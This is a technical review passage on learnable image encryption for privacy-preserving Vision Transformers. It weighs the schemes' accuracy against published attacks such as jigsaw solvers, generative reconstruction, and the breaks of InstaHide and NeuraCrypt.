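| Scheme | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
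|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka | ShakeDrop | 96.70 → 94.49 | 83.59 → 75.48 |
| Tanaka | ViT | 99.00 → 91.37 | 92.60 → 67.95 |
| Madono and colleagues | ShakeDrop | 96.70 → 83.06 | 83.59 → 62.97 |
| Madono and colleagues | ViT | 99.00 → 40.64 | 92.60 → 17.15 |
| Pixel-based | ResNet-18 | 95.53 → 92.03 | no result |
| Pixel-based | ViT | 99.00 → 87.57 | 92.60 → 67.97 |
| Nagamori and colleagues | ViT, adapted to the key | 99.00 → 98.98 | 92.60 → 92.58 |

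On CIFAR-10, Tanaka's scheme lowers ShakeDrop's accuracy by about 2 percentage points and the ViT's by nearly 8, even though the ViT is better at classifying plain images. The ViT's pre-training on plain images helps much less when the patches are scrambled. On CIFAR-100, the same scrambling lowers the same ViT's accuracy by almost 25 points.

### Why a finished model loses nothing

When the owner encrypts a finished model, the two key matrices cancel in the patch embedding, so the provider's machine computes the same class scores as the plain model. The matching 99.03% accuracy is therefore mainly evidence that the software works. Plain and encrypted accuracy should also match on chest X-rays, or when the model is inaccurate. If the diagnostics company's plain model misses one pneumonia case in five, its encrypted model will miss the same cases.

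The same goes for the test in *Combined Use of Federated Learning and Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification*, where Nagamori and Kiya (2023) added federated learning. They divided the training images among ten simulated participants, with 5,000 each. Every participant trained a copy of a ViT on its own plain images, and a server averaged the ten sets of weights after each of ten passes. After training, they encrypted the combined model and scrambled the test images. The encrypted model scored 97.7% on CIFAR-10, against 97.8% for a plain model trained normally, and both scored 85.1% on CIFAR-100. Since the encryption cancels, any real difference would come from the federated training. The 0.1-point gap on CIFAR-10 is about ten images out of 10,000, which is well within chance.

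In practice the cancellation can be slightly off. Sueyoshi and colleagues encrypted published object detectors and tested them on two large collections of annotated photographs, COCO and LVIS. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, encryption lowered average precision, the usual score for this task, by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The smallest model, for example, fell from 51.4 to 50.1 overall on COCO, and from 35.6 to 32.9 on small objects.

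Sueyoshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the JPEG compression used in COCO. Compression of the original files alone can't fully explain it, because the plain models received the same compressed photographs. The explanation would make sense if the scrambled pictures went through JPEG compression again before the test, since that prevents the exact cancellation.

### When the model learns from scrambled images

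If the provider fine-tunes an ordinary pre-trained ViT on scrambled images, the model's embeddings don't cancel the scrambling at the start. The patch embedding was trained on plain patches and the position embedding on patches in their usual order, so fine-tuning has to adapt the model to the scrambling as well as to the task. Nagamori and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy after 15 passes through the training data, with and without first adjusting the two embeddings to the key.

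| Scrambling | Embeddings adjusted first | Embeddings left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling only | 99.05% | 97.78% |
| Block permutation only | 98.93% | 94.25% |
| Both | 98.98% | 72.86% |

The plain model scored 99.00%. Without the adjustment, pixel shuffling lowered accuracy by about 1 point and block permutation by about 5, but the two together lowered it by 26. With the adjustment, all three results were within a few images of the plain model's. The unadjusted model needed more passes to reach a given training accuracy, so slower learning probably explains some of the loss.

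In *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation*, Lin, Imaizumi and Kiya (2025) shuffled pixels within blocks, left the blocks in place, and trained for 200 passes. Fine-tuning the whole ViT gave 98.16% accuracy on plain images and 96.16% on scrambled ones, so long training did not remove the accuracy loss from pixel shuffling.

Lin and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. It did as well as full fine-tuning on plain images, with 98.36% accuracy, but dropped to 90.05% on scrambled ones. When they trained the patch embedding as well, accuracy on scrambled images rose to 96.35%, still with under 1% as many trained parameters as full fine-tuning. Most of the damage from pixel shuffling is evidently in the patch embedding and can be repaired there.

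### A different key for every image

All of these results depend on the training and query images sharing one key, which is awkward for a service with many clients. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (2024) points out that earlier learnable encryption was not designed for training with several clients.

Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya (2025), in *Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer*, let most of the key change from one image to the next. Their method has two parts:

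- One key sets the order of the blocks. The model creator and all the clients share it, and the creator reorders the position embedding to match, as in the earlier schemes.
- Another key shuffles the pixels and colour channels inside each block. The client draws a new one for every image, and can even draw one for every block.

The client has the original picture and never needs to unscramble its query, so it can discard the pixel key after use. The title's "without key management" is a slight overstatement, because the block key is still shared.

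A single patch embedding can't undo thousands of different shuffles, so the creator scrambles each training image with its own pixel key and fine-tunes the model on the scrambled images. This pushes the model towards features that stay the same under any shuffle. Shuffling reorders the pixels in a region but keeps the same collection of values. A patch of blue sky still contains many values typical of blue sky, although shuffling the colour channels makes them harder to use.

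Hirose and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on 30 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64 photographs, using 15,000 images for training and 1,500 for testing. They report these results:

| Training key | Query key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | The same key | Slightly below plain accuracy, by an amount that depends on the dataset |
| One shared key | A new pixel key per image | A large drop on both datasets |
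| A new pixel key per image | A new pixel key per image | Over 90% on CIFAR-10; a visible loss on Tiny ImageNet |

They report an improvement of 82% on CIFAR-10 and 83% on Tiny ImageNet from the second row to the third. If these are percentage points, the model trained with one key classified at most 18% of the CIFAR-10 queries correctly, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The pattern was similar when they trained the models from scratch.

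Accuracy improves if the shuffling stays within smaller areas. Hirose and colleagues divide each 16-by-16 block into sub-blocks and move pixels only within each sub-block, so the model still receives a rough mosaic of the original. Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the test images. In an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture, an 8-by-8 sub-block covers little more than one original pixel. In Tiny ImageNet, it covers a little over two original pixels in each direction. Hirose and colleagues expect larger losses on high-resolution images.

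Their later work on segmentation gives a clearer measure of this effect. Hirose and colleagues trained a ViT-based model to label every pixel in 768-by-768-pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They used a new key for every image and left the blocks in place.

| Images | Pixels labelled correctly | Mean overlap with the true regions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.90% | 61.63% |
| Shuffled in 4-by-4 sub-blocks | 91.65% | 56.13% |
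| Shuffled in 8-by-8 sub-blocks | 90.26% | 50.00% |
| Shuffled in whole 16-by-16 blocks | 88.44% | 44.51% |

The share of correct pixels barely changes, presumably because roads and buildings fill most of a street scene. The overlap score, which counts every class equally, including small things like signs, falls by 17 points with the largest blocks. Smaller sub-blocks recover much of this loss but leave more of the scene's structure visible.

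Changing the block order for every image as well seems to reduce accuracy much more. Itabashi, Sawada and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation*, did this in a federated test with five participants, and also moved the sub-blocks around. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.44% without encryption to 88.84% when they scrambled half the blocks, and to 51.36% when they scrambled them all. This is plausible, since a position embedding can't match an order that keeps changing. But they used a smaller ViT than usual and trained for only ten passes, so block order may not account for the whole difference from the 2025 result.

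The scrambling takes little time. For the 2025 method, Hirose and colleagues report an average of 0.034 seconds per 224-by-224 image, and call this negligible next to 37 seconds for inference on CIFAR-10. But the 37 seconds appear to cover all 10,000 test images. If so, classifying one image takes about 0.004 seconds on their graphics card, and scrambling it takes about nine times as long, though both times are too short for a hospital sending a few X-rays to notice.

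### Tasks other than naming the subject

A classifier can often name an animal from its colour and texture, even if it can't tell which way up the animal is. Ranke and colleagues therefore tested scrambled images on three tasks, using photographs of 15 kinds of animal:

- In classification, the network names the animal. It scored 87.00% on plain images, and guessing would give 6.67%.
- In angle prediction, the network sees two rotated copies of a picture and estimates the angle between them. Its average error on plain images was 2.48 degrees, against 90 for guessing.
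- In jigsaw solving, the network puts 16, 36 or 64 shuffled pieces of a picture back in place. Guessing places 6.25% of the pieces correctly in the smallest puzzle and 1.56% in the largest.

They trained every network from scratch on transformed images, with no key and no adaptation layers. This test is harder than the conditions most of these schemes were designed for. It does not apply to a model encrypted after training, because the scrambling then cancels out for any task.

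Classification accuracy stayed above chance under every transformation, and was 57.10% even when the blur was so heavy that only smears of colour remained. Blur harmed angle estimation less than classification, because the coarse layout of a picture is enough to show how far it has been rotated.

Block size affected the block-wise schemes differently. Tanaka's scheme, which shuffles pixels inside blocks, did worse at classification as the blocks grew. The photo-sharing scheme did better with larger blocks, because each one keeps a larger piece of the picture intact. The extended scheme of Madono and colleagues combines both kinds of disruption. At every block size, its classification accuracy was comparatively low but still above chance, and its angle prediction was badly impaired. Ranke and colleagues found that transformations with similar classification accuracy could differ substantially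 in how well they preserved angles, so a hospital that needs measurements or the location of a finding can't rely on a classification score.

In the jigsaw tests, the solvers learned regularities produced by one particular key rather than how neighbouring parts of an animal fit together. They solved puzzles with high accuracy under pixel shuffling and several of the combined schemes, but when Ranke and colleagues tested them on images scrambled with a different key, their accuracy fell sharply towards chance. The high accuracy under the original key is therefore not good evidence that the spatial layout survived.

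A further test supports this, using images in which the order of pixels inside each block is lost, much like shuffling every block with its own key. With no repeated pattern to learn, jigsaw accuracy fell to near chance when the blocks were at least as large as the puzzle pieces. Classification accuracy stayed close to that on plain images for small blocks, but dropped to 27.75% when pixel order was lost across the whole image. Accuracy depends on block size in the same way with per-image keys.

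Ranke and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed, so small differences between schemes may be due to chance. They have also not yet shown that their three tasks predict performance on full-scale detection or segmentation.

### Which pictures the evidence covers

Most of the accuracy figures come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images were enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels. Tiny ImageNet images start at 64 pixels. Nagamori and colleagues also used Imagenette, an easy ten-class selection from ImageNet, where their adapted model and the plain model both scored 99.2%. The photo-sharing scheme reached only 90.62% on Imagenette with a ViT. Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette are both drawn from ImageNet, so a ViT pre-trained on the full ImageNet had already learned from unencrypted pictures of much the same classes. A hospital's model would not have had that training for its own diagnoses.

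Most of the larger pictures were used for tasks other than classification, with street scenes at 768 pixels and object detection at about 1,024. But Ranke and colleagues classified animals at 416 pixels.

Few of the accuracy tests used medical images. Ahmad, Kim and Shin (2025) report in *Learnable Encryption with a Diffusion Property* that their scheme worked in simulations on a COVID-19 dataset. None of the per-image-key tests used medical images, and Hirose and colleagues leave higher resolutions, more classes and small training sets, all of which are normal in hospitals, to future work.

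Resolution could matter most. If a client shrinks a chest X-ray from 2,000 pixels across to 224, an 8-by-8 sub-block covers about 71 original pixels in each direction, compared with about one in CIFAR-10. Shuffling inside that area could remove the outline of a small nodule. Shrinking the image might also remove it, but that would affect the unencrypted baseline too, so it would not count as accuracy lost to encryption.

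## What can someone without the key learn from the encrypted images?

Designers of encrypted ViTs usually argue that their schemes are secure because an attacker has only scrambled images and there are far too many keys to try. Qi and colleagues made this case in 2022 for their scheme, which moves 16-by-16 blocks around and shuffles the pixels in each 8-by-8 quarter. They assumed that the attacker knows everything except the key, counted the possible keys, and ran three known attacks on scrambled CIFAR-10 pictures, none of which recovered anything recognisable. Later that year, Hitoshi Kiya, one of the scheme's four designers, co-wrote an attack that almost completely restored pictures scrambled by the same steps.

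### Why a huge number of keys settles so little

A 224-by-224 image has 196 blocks. Any of them can go in the first place, any of the remaining 195 in the second, and so on, so the number of possible orders is

$$196! = 196 \times 195 \times \dots \times 1 \approx 2^{1215},$$

a number with 366 digits. Shuffling the 64 pixels of each quarter multiplies this by $64! \approx 2^{296}$, which gives the $2^{1511}$ keys that Qi and colleagues report. AES, the standard cipher for files and network traffic, has at most $2^{256}$ keys, and nobody can search even those. Guessing the key to a scrambled image is hopeless.

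An attacker has faster methods than guessing. A 1,000-piece jigsaw has $1000!$ possible arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits, but people finish one in a few evenings because they can check whether two pieces fit without knowing where the others go. Among 196 blocks, there are only $196 \times 195 = 38{,}220$ ways to put one directly to the right of another, and a computer can check them all quickly. AES doesn't allow this kind of partial progress, because a key with one wrong bit produces the same sort of gibberish as a key with every bit wrong.

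Someone without the key can learn about the original picture from a scrambled image because moving a block leaves its contents intact, shuffling pixels leaves their values intact, and neighbouring pixels in a real picture usually have similar values. The ViT makes this easier because all its patches must share one shuffle, so a single picture contains 784 patch quarters that follow the same hidden order.

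### The first attacks

The earliest attacks were on Tanaka's scheme and the pixel-based scheme, which both keep each part of an image roughly where it was. In *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, Chang and Case (2020) said they knew of no earlier paper that had clearly demonstrated such an attack.

Against Tanaka's scheme, they assumed a chosen-plaintext attacker, who can get up to 16 tiny images of their own encrypted under the victim's key. Those images were enough to completely recover any other image encrypted under the same key, including its colours. They attacked a slightly simplified version of the scheme because they could not reconcile Tanaka's step of splitting each value into two four-bit halves with the published code. They had no ciphertext-only attack on this scheme, but their abstract is easy to misread on this point, and later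 papers, including that of Qi and colleagues, cite them for such an attack.

In the variant of the pixel-based scheme where all images share a key, Chang and Case could fully recover a target image using only one chosen image of the same size. In the other variant, every image has a fresh key, so a chosen image doesn't help. They instead worked from the encrypted image alone and recovered enough of the original to make its objects recognisable. The scheme leaves every pixel in place and each has only 48 possible versions, so the smoothness of ordinary pictures reveals most of the scene. Their simpler attack would fail on a picture in pure black and white because it has no gradual changes.

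Sirichotedumrong and Kiya (2020), in *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks*, compared four attacks on encrypted images from STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs. They dismissed the first, guessing the key, by counting the possible keys. The second was Chang and Case's simpler attack, which looks for edges. The other two train a neural network to unscramble images, one using originals paired with their encrypted versions and the other using encrypted images and unrelated plain ones.

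The comparison also covered two schemes that disguise images with a neural network and use no key. The scores below are the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and recovered images, where 1 means identical.

| Scheme | Edge-based attack | Network trained on matched pairs | Network trained on unmatched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based, one key for all images | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
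| Pixel-based, a fresh key per image | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Tanaka | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Disguising network trained with the classifier | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| GAN-based disguising network | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

Fresh keys made no difference to the edge-based attack, which never tries to find the key. They did reduce what the trained networks recovered.

The 0.72 for Tanaka's scheme should worry a hospital most. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya encrypted half of the 5,000 training images and left the other half plain, so the attacker never saw the original of any encrypted image. A cloud firm that stores encrypted X-rays and has a public collection of unencrypted ones is in much the same position.

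The paper calls all four attacks ciphertext-only, a label that is too favorable to the schemes in one case and unfair to them in another. Training a network on matched pairs of original and encrypted images under the victim's key is a known-plaintext attack, so the 0.91 result is weak evidence of what a provider that has never seen an original could learn. The paper notes that an attacker couldn't prepare such pairs for the GAN-based scheme because its disguising network isn't public.

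SSIM is also a poor measure of whether a person could recognise the picture. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya count the pixel-based scheme with fresh keys as broken by the unmatched attack, with a score of 0.15. They are inconsistent about Tanaka's scheme, which scores 0.11 under the edge-based attack. Their text says the attack recovered the visual information, but their summary table lists the scheme as robust.

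### Putting the blocks back together

None of those attacks works well when the blocks have been moved around. An attacker can instead use a jigsaw solver, a program that assembles square pieces by comparing their edges. One has solved a puzzle of 30,745 pieces. *On the Security of Block Scrambling-Based EtC Systems* (Chuman, Kurihara and Kiya, 2018) applies such solvers to the photo-sharing scheme. Each block in that scheme has only 96 possible versions, so a solver can try them all.

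The solvers do best with few, large blocks. In *Security Evaluation of Compressible Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2022), Chuman and Kiya tested the photo-sharing scheme on 30 CIFAR-10 pictures at their original 32-by-32 size. The largest correctly joined part averaged 94% of the picture with four blocks and 51% with 16. But they encrypted each picture under 20 different keys and kept the best result, so one attempt on one encrypted image would usually do worse.

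With an extended version that used separate keys for the three colour channels, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.06. A single block is already a quarter or a sixteenth of the picture, so these are the lowest possible scores, and the solver had joined essentially no blocks.

Pixel shuffling stops ordinary jigsaw puzzle solvers, because the edges of shuffled blocks no longer match, but it has not stopped every solver as intended. On pictures scrambled by the steps of Qi and colleagues, a standard solver reached an average SSIM of only 0.35. The attack in *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack on Block-wise Image Encryption* (Chuman and Kiya, 2022) reached 0.97, averaged over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. This ciphertext-only attack needs just one encrypted picture, with no originals or training, and relies on all the quarters sharing one shuffle.

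The fuller version, *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-Based Attack on Image Encryption Using Vision Transformer* (Chuman and Kiya, 2023), reports 0.96 on 100 pictures. On a desktop computer it took about as long as the older solvers. This version also set the attack beside five others on five schemes:

- For the ViT scheme, the new attack restored nearly everything and the others failed.
- For the photo-sharing scheme, the solver built for it correctly joined about half of each picture, with an average largest part of 0.48.
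- For the pixel-based scheme, the edge-based attack worked.
- For Tanaka's scheme, a network trained on matched pairs reached 0.46, with pairs made under different keys. Chuman and Kiya call these images "almost reconstructed", which seems strong for that score.
- The extended scheme of Madono and colleagues resisted every attack.

The last scheme resists the puzzle attack because it gives every block its own key, and the separate keys are also why a ViT classifies its images so badly. When a scheme shuffles every block the same way, a ViT can cancel the shuffle, but the puzzle attack can exploit the same regularity.

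However, the near-perfect scores come from pictures that are easy to restore. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image sevenfold makes it very smooth, so neighbouring edges match unusually well. A sharper picture would probably be harder to restore. Chuman, Ono and Kiya (2023), in *Security Evaluation of Compressible and Learnable Image Encryption*, give some evidence that the attack doesn't depend on this smoothness alone. They adapted it to a ViT scheme whose images can be JPEG-compressed, and tested 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and the larger STL-10, all compressed after scrambling. The attack still restored them at a fairly low JPEG quality, as long as the file kept colour at full resolution. Storing colour at a lower resolution, as JPEG often does, made the attack harder, but some pictures were still partly restored, with a largest joined part of 0.4.

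That scheme, too, used separate keys per colour channel for rotation and inversion. The 2022 solver had failed completely against a similar arrangement. In these papers, "robust" means robust against the attacks tried so far, and that assessment has changed twice, each time within a year.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other encrypted ViTs. The published attack deals with shuffles of 64 positions that are the same for all three colours. Later schemes, such as those of Horio and colleagues and Sueyoshi and colleagues, rearrange all the values in a block with one larger permutation matrix, and none of the puzzle-solver papers tests that. Chuman and Kiya expect their attack to be feasible whenever all blocks share a key, as they do in these schemes.

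Horio and colleagues also weaken the scrambling to regain accuracy. In one setting, they leave 120 of the 196 blocks and 500 of the 768 values per block in their original positions, which raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.80% to 97.30%. They report no security tests, although an image with three-fifths of its blocks in place is an obvious case to test.

### Recovering traits instead of the picture

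An attacker may not need the exact image. It might be enough to learn that an encrypted portrait shows a bearded man with glasses. *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2023) targets such traits using a generative model, which can produce realistic images on request.

Their attacker knows the scrambling method and has many ordinary images of the same kind as the client's. They acknowledge that this is more than a strict ciphertext-only attacker has. But the attacker has no originals of the client's images and no access to the client's key, so the assumption fits a cloud firm that knows it is handling faces or chest X-rays.

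The attack relies on CLIP, a network from OpenAI that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists, and a similarity of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. MaungMaung and Kiya encrypted the same image under two different keys and found that the two results often had a similarity above 0.9. An attacker can therefore train a model on their own pictures, encrypted with keys they chose, and use it on pictures encrypted with somebody else's key.

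The 0.9 similarity doesn't by itself prove that the scrambled image reveals anything about the original. CLIP might also produce a high similarity for two images of random static, or for scrambled images of two different people. MaungMaung and Kiya compare one picture under different keys, so their figure doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from the picture and how much from the scrambling. The reconstructions are better evidence that scrambled images leak information.

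For these they used CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, and kept 2,000 for testing. They built the attack twice, once around StyleGAN, which specialises in faces, and once around a diffusion model, which can learn any kind of picture. The results depended heavily on the scheme:

| Scheme | What the reconstructed faces showed |
|---|---|
| Photo-sharing | Skin colour, sex, beard and glasses, under any key |
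| Pixel-based | Similar traits from the StyleGAN version; little from the diffusion version |
| Tanaka | Some correct traits from the diffusion version, mixed with false ones; nothing identifying from StyleGAN |
| Madono and colleagues | An average face from StyleGAN; too little information to guide the diffusion model |

The photo-sharing scheme protects images least because its blocks keep their texture and colour so that JPEG can compress them. Earlier neural-network attacks recovered nothing from it because its blocks are out of order, but the generative models work without restoring the order.

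The model generates new faces rather than recovering the original photographs. It fills in whatever the encrypted image doesn't determine with realistic detail, so a viewer can't tell which features are real. With Tanaka's scheme, some of the features were wrong.

MaungMaung and Kiya tried to measure this by running a classifier for 40 facial traits on 19,962 portraits. It was right 91.71% of the time on the plain images, 80.49% on the diffusion model's reconstructions and 76.62% on StyleGAN's. But many of the traits are rare, so guessing without a picture can also score well. If one person in twenty wears a hat, always answering "no hat" is right 95% of the time. The paper doesn't report how accurate such guessing would be across all 40 traits, so the averages can't show how much information the attack recovered.

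The ImageNet tests covered only the diffusion model and the photo-sharing scheme. The diffusion model recovered the general look of a picture but no detail, and did badly with complex scenes or several objects. A model trained on faces was useless for anything else.

Nobody could diagnose a hospital patient from an invented chest X-ray. But an attacker who reliably learned the patient's sex, or that the patient has a pacemaker, would have learned something that semantic security is meant to hide. None of these experiments used medical images, and this experiment didn't include the ViT scheme that combines block and pixel shuffling.

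### The designers' replies

One defense against the puzzle attack is to replace the permutation matrix with a random orthogonal one, as Kiya and colleagues did in 2023. The attack compares pixel values at the edges of blocks, but the orthogonal matrix mixes the values within each block, so the attacker no longer has the original pixel values to compare.

That is a sensible argument against the attack as published, but none of the puzzle-solver papers above tested an orthogonal matrix. All blocks and images also still share one matrix.

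The other response is to stop sharing the pixel key, as Hirose and colleagues do. They assume that the provider is untrusted and that the model creator and the other clients are "semi-trusted", meaning that they follow the rules but may be curious, leak a key or work with an outsider. The attacker still has only encrypted images.

Hirose and colleagues gave the attacker the block key in their security test, which is reasonable because every client holds it. That left only the pixel shuffling to protect the picture. They ran the pixel-restoring part of the 2023 puzzle attack on 100 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 300 from Tiny ImageNet, and its output looked much like the scrambled input. They scored the output by SSIM and by PSNR, which is higher when the pixel values are closer to the originals. Both scores were low, and Hirose and colleagues conclude that the method is robust against puzzle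 solvers.

The result is believable, but it depends on which keys vary. The 2023 attack works on one picture at a time, so changing the key between pictures shouldn't hinder it as long as all the blocks within a picture share a shuffle. Giving different blocks different shuffles, which the method also allows, removes the regularity the attack needs. The attack should then fail, much as it did on the scheme of Madono and colleagues, but that is little evidence of how an attack designed for the new scheme would do.

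Even when PSNR and SSIM are low, anyone who has the block key can still see a coarse mosaic of the picture, because shuffling pixels within a small square doesn't change the square's average brightness. With the smaller sub-blocks, the mosaic is 28 squares across. That is nearly the original resolution of a CIFAR-10 image that has been enlarged, but a chest X-ray would look very blurred.

For their other security claims, Hirose and colleagues offer calculations and arguments:

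| Attack | Their evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the key | A count of keys, which by their formula comes to about $2^{235{,}000}$ with separate keys for all 8-by-8 sub-blocks | Every attack other than guessing |
| Neural networks | An argument: earlier block-wise schemes resisted such attacks, and varying keys should make this one stronger | MaungMaung and Kiya trained their StyleGAN attack on changing keys, and it revealed traits under two of their four schemes |
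| Known or chosen originals | An argument: these attacks try to find the key, and nobody uses the pixel key again | The block key stays the same for all images and clients |

The second argument may be right, since thorough shuffling inside each block destroys much more than the photo-sharing scheme does, but the evidence so far is not enough to tell. Hirose and colleagues list tests with broader attack models as future work.

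### Attackers the tests leave out

Apart from Chang and Case, these papers mostly aim to study an attacker who has encrypted images and knows the method. Several realistic attackers don't fit that description.

The most obvious attacker is someone who has a few of the original images. In a service where everyone shares one key, each film that becomes public could help expose everyone else's films. Chang and Case showed how completely the older schemes fail once an attacker can choose which images get encrypted. For the encrypted ViTs, none of the tests above gives the attacker even one original image that the client has encrypted.

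The tests also give the attacker the images without the model. A real provider has both, and the model's owner used the same key to compute the encrypted embeddings. The puzzle-solver and generative experiments don't measure how much an encrypted ViT would help the attacker.

A third omission is useful information that a provider could learn without producing a picture, such as which scrambled films match. All these attacks try to produce a picture and count as failures when it is unrecognisable, and SSIM scores would not show whether the provider had learned anything else.

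Chang and Case were outside researchers, but Kiya co-authored all the other attack papers from 2018 to 2023 described here, as well as most of the ViT schemes. The group deserves credit for continuing to break its own work, but designers tend to test the weaknesses they have thought of. Standard ciphers earn trust mainly by surviving years of attacks by people who want to break them.

The most recent attack, *Ciphertext-Only Attack on Grayscale-Based EtC Image Encryption via Component Separation* (2026), comes from Kiya's former department at Tokyo Metropolitan University. It concerns photo sharing, not ViTs. It attacks a greyscale version of the block scrambling that separates brightness from colour, which specialists had considered safe from jigsaw solvers. An older solver got about 0.1% of neighbouring blocks right on this version, no better than chance. The new attack got 25.61% right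 on 500 photographs, each cut into 945 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels.

The attack put only 2.19% of blocks in their correct places, but 72.4% of the results still shared enough distinctive points with the original for software to match the two. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and the same picture size, the attack often failed. These results have some bearing on X-rays, which also lack colour, since missing colour makes reassembly harder but evidently not impossible.

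None of these papers presents an independent attack on the encrypted ViTs from 2024 to 2026. Other papers may, and the lack of an attack here is not evidence that the schemes would withstand one.

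## Can an encoding that ordinary models learn from be proved private?

An encoding that withstands one attack may still fail against the next. A proof could cover attackers nobody has thought of yet, so several groups have asked what can be proved about instance encoding, a broad family of methods. These methods transform each image once, and an ordinary learning program then works on the results as if they were images. They include block-wise encryption, blending images together, and passing images through a secret neural network.

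The encoding has to keep the information that distinguishes pneumonia from no pneumonia and hide everything else. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since unchanged X-rays stay fully useful and blank images reveal nothing. Replacing each X-ray with the correct diagnosis would meet both requirements perfectly, but anyone who could do that would already have a perfect classifier and no need to train one.

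### A game with two X-rays

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) test privacy with a variant of the game that defines semantic security. The attacker picks two X-rays with the same diagnosis and must guess which one is in an encoded dataset. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a right answer minus one half. The shared diagnosis makes the game easier for the encoding's designer, because an encoding can reveal every diagnosis without giving the attacker an advantage.

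Their most general theorem covers any encoding, including one that processes the whole dataset together. Suppose a learner trained on the encoded data gets at least 51% of ordinary images right, except with a small probability $\delta$. Suppose also that it can learn a yes-or-no rule and the opposite rule, and that the encoder knows the rule only from the labelled examples. For a dataset of $n$ images, some attacker then has an advantage of at least

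$$\frac{0.99 - 2\delta}{3n}.$$

The attack takes about as long as training one model. Roughly, opposite rules must lead to opposite models, so their encoded datasets must differ visibly. Replacing one example at a time turns the first dataset into the second, so at least one replacement must cause at least an average share of the difference.

With 5,000 films, the attacker's guaranteed advantage is about 0.00007, so the attacker is right 50.007% of the time. Cryptographers would still call the scheme broken, since they expect an attacker's advantage to shrink far faster than $1/n$, but a hospital could reasonably ignore a leak this small.

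The theorems about encoding images separately from their labels are more worrying. In these theorems, the attacker sees the encoding of one image and can run the encoder and the learner. If the learner can use the same encodings to predict many unrelated traits, the predictions together work like a fingerprint. Twenty independent yes-or-no traits have about a million combinations, so two images will rarely match on all of them.

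Encodings designed for a single task have limits too. Carlini and colleagues prove that if a model classifies the encoded images reasonably well, then either an attacker can tell encodings apart or someone can efficiently extract a nearly perfect classifier. If the model misses the same pneumonia case every time, the attacker can pair that film with a pneumonia film the model gets right and use the model's answers to tell their encodings apart. If the mistakes instead vary at random from one encoding to the next, encoding each film many times and taking the majority answer removes them, which gives a nearly perfect classifier. Such classifiers are rare in medicine, so the attack is more likely.

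All of this concerns telling images apart. Carlini and colleagues state that their theorems don't rule out an encoding that prevents people from recovering the picture.

### InstaHide

Their next target, InstaHide, failed at that too. Huang, Song, Li and Arora published it in 2020, and it won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. Its strongest version blends each private training image with another private image and four public ones, then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. It makes a new blend for every pass through the training data.

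InstaHide's designers published a challenge of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 in under an hour. They had the encodings, the blended labels released with them, and general knowledge of what photographs look like, but none of the private originals. The attack worked because different encodings of the same picture were recognisably related, the weakness that the theorems predict.

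Two InstaHide settings that its designers expected to add security did not prevent attacks. Blending in more images, even more than 100, left it open to the same attack. Releasing only one encoding per private image meant that the attacker needed a different method and had to know the public images used in the blends, but that method worked most of the time. All the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the exact quality of the recovered copies may not carry over to X-rays.

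### NeuraCrypt

Unlike InstaHide, *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses a long-term secret key. It was designed to let hospitals publish encoded X-rays with their diagnoses, so that anyone could train on them. The key is a neural network with random weights, which the hospital keeps secret. The network cuts each X-ray into patches, transforms every patch in the same way, adds a secret position vector and outputs the patches in a fresh random order. Yala and colleagues modelled this on the patch embedding of a vision transformer, so NeuraCrypt resembles block-wise encryption with extra non-linear steps.

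Yala and colleagues consider semantic security excessive here because the diagnoses are public anyway. Their standard is that an encoded X-ray should reveal nothing beyond its label, and they prove that an ideal scheme could meet it. The ideal scheme secretly shuffles all possible pneumonia X-rays among themselves and all possible healthy X-rays among themselves, then replaces each X-ray with the one that took its place. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn only the diagnosis. But nobody can build this scheme without knowing the diagnosis of every possible X-ray, so they approximated it with random networks. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover these networks. They report that the encoding resisted the attacks they tried and that models trained on encoded X-rays were competitive with models trained on plain ones.

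NeuraCrypt resisted attack for about two months. In *NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021), the attacker receives a set of original images and their encodings in shuffled order, and has to match each image to its encoding. Random guessing would get one match right on average. The attack correctly matched all 14,643 X-rays in NeuraCrypt's own public challenge in under six hours on one machine. It also correctly matched all 10,000 ImageNet images tested, whether the secret network had 2, 7 or 15 layers.

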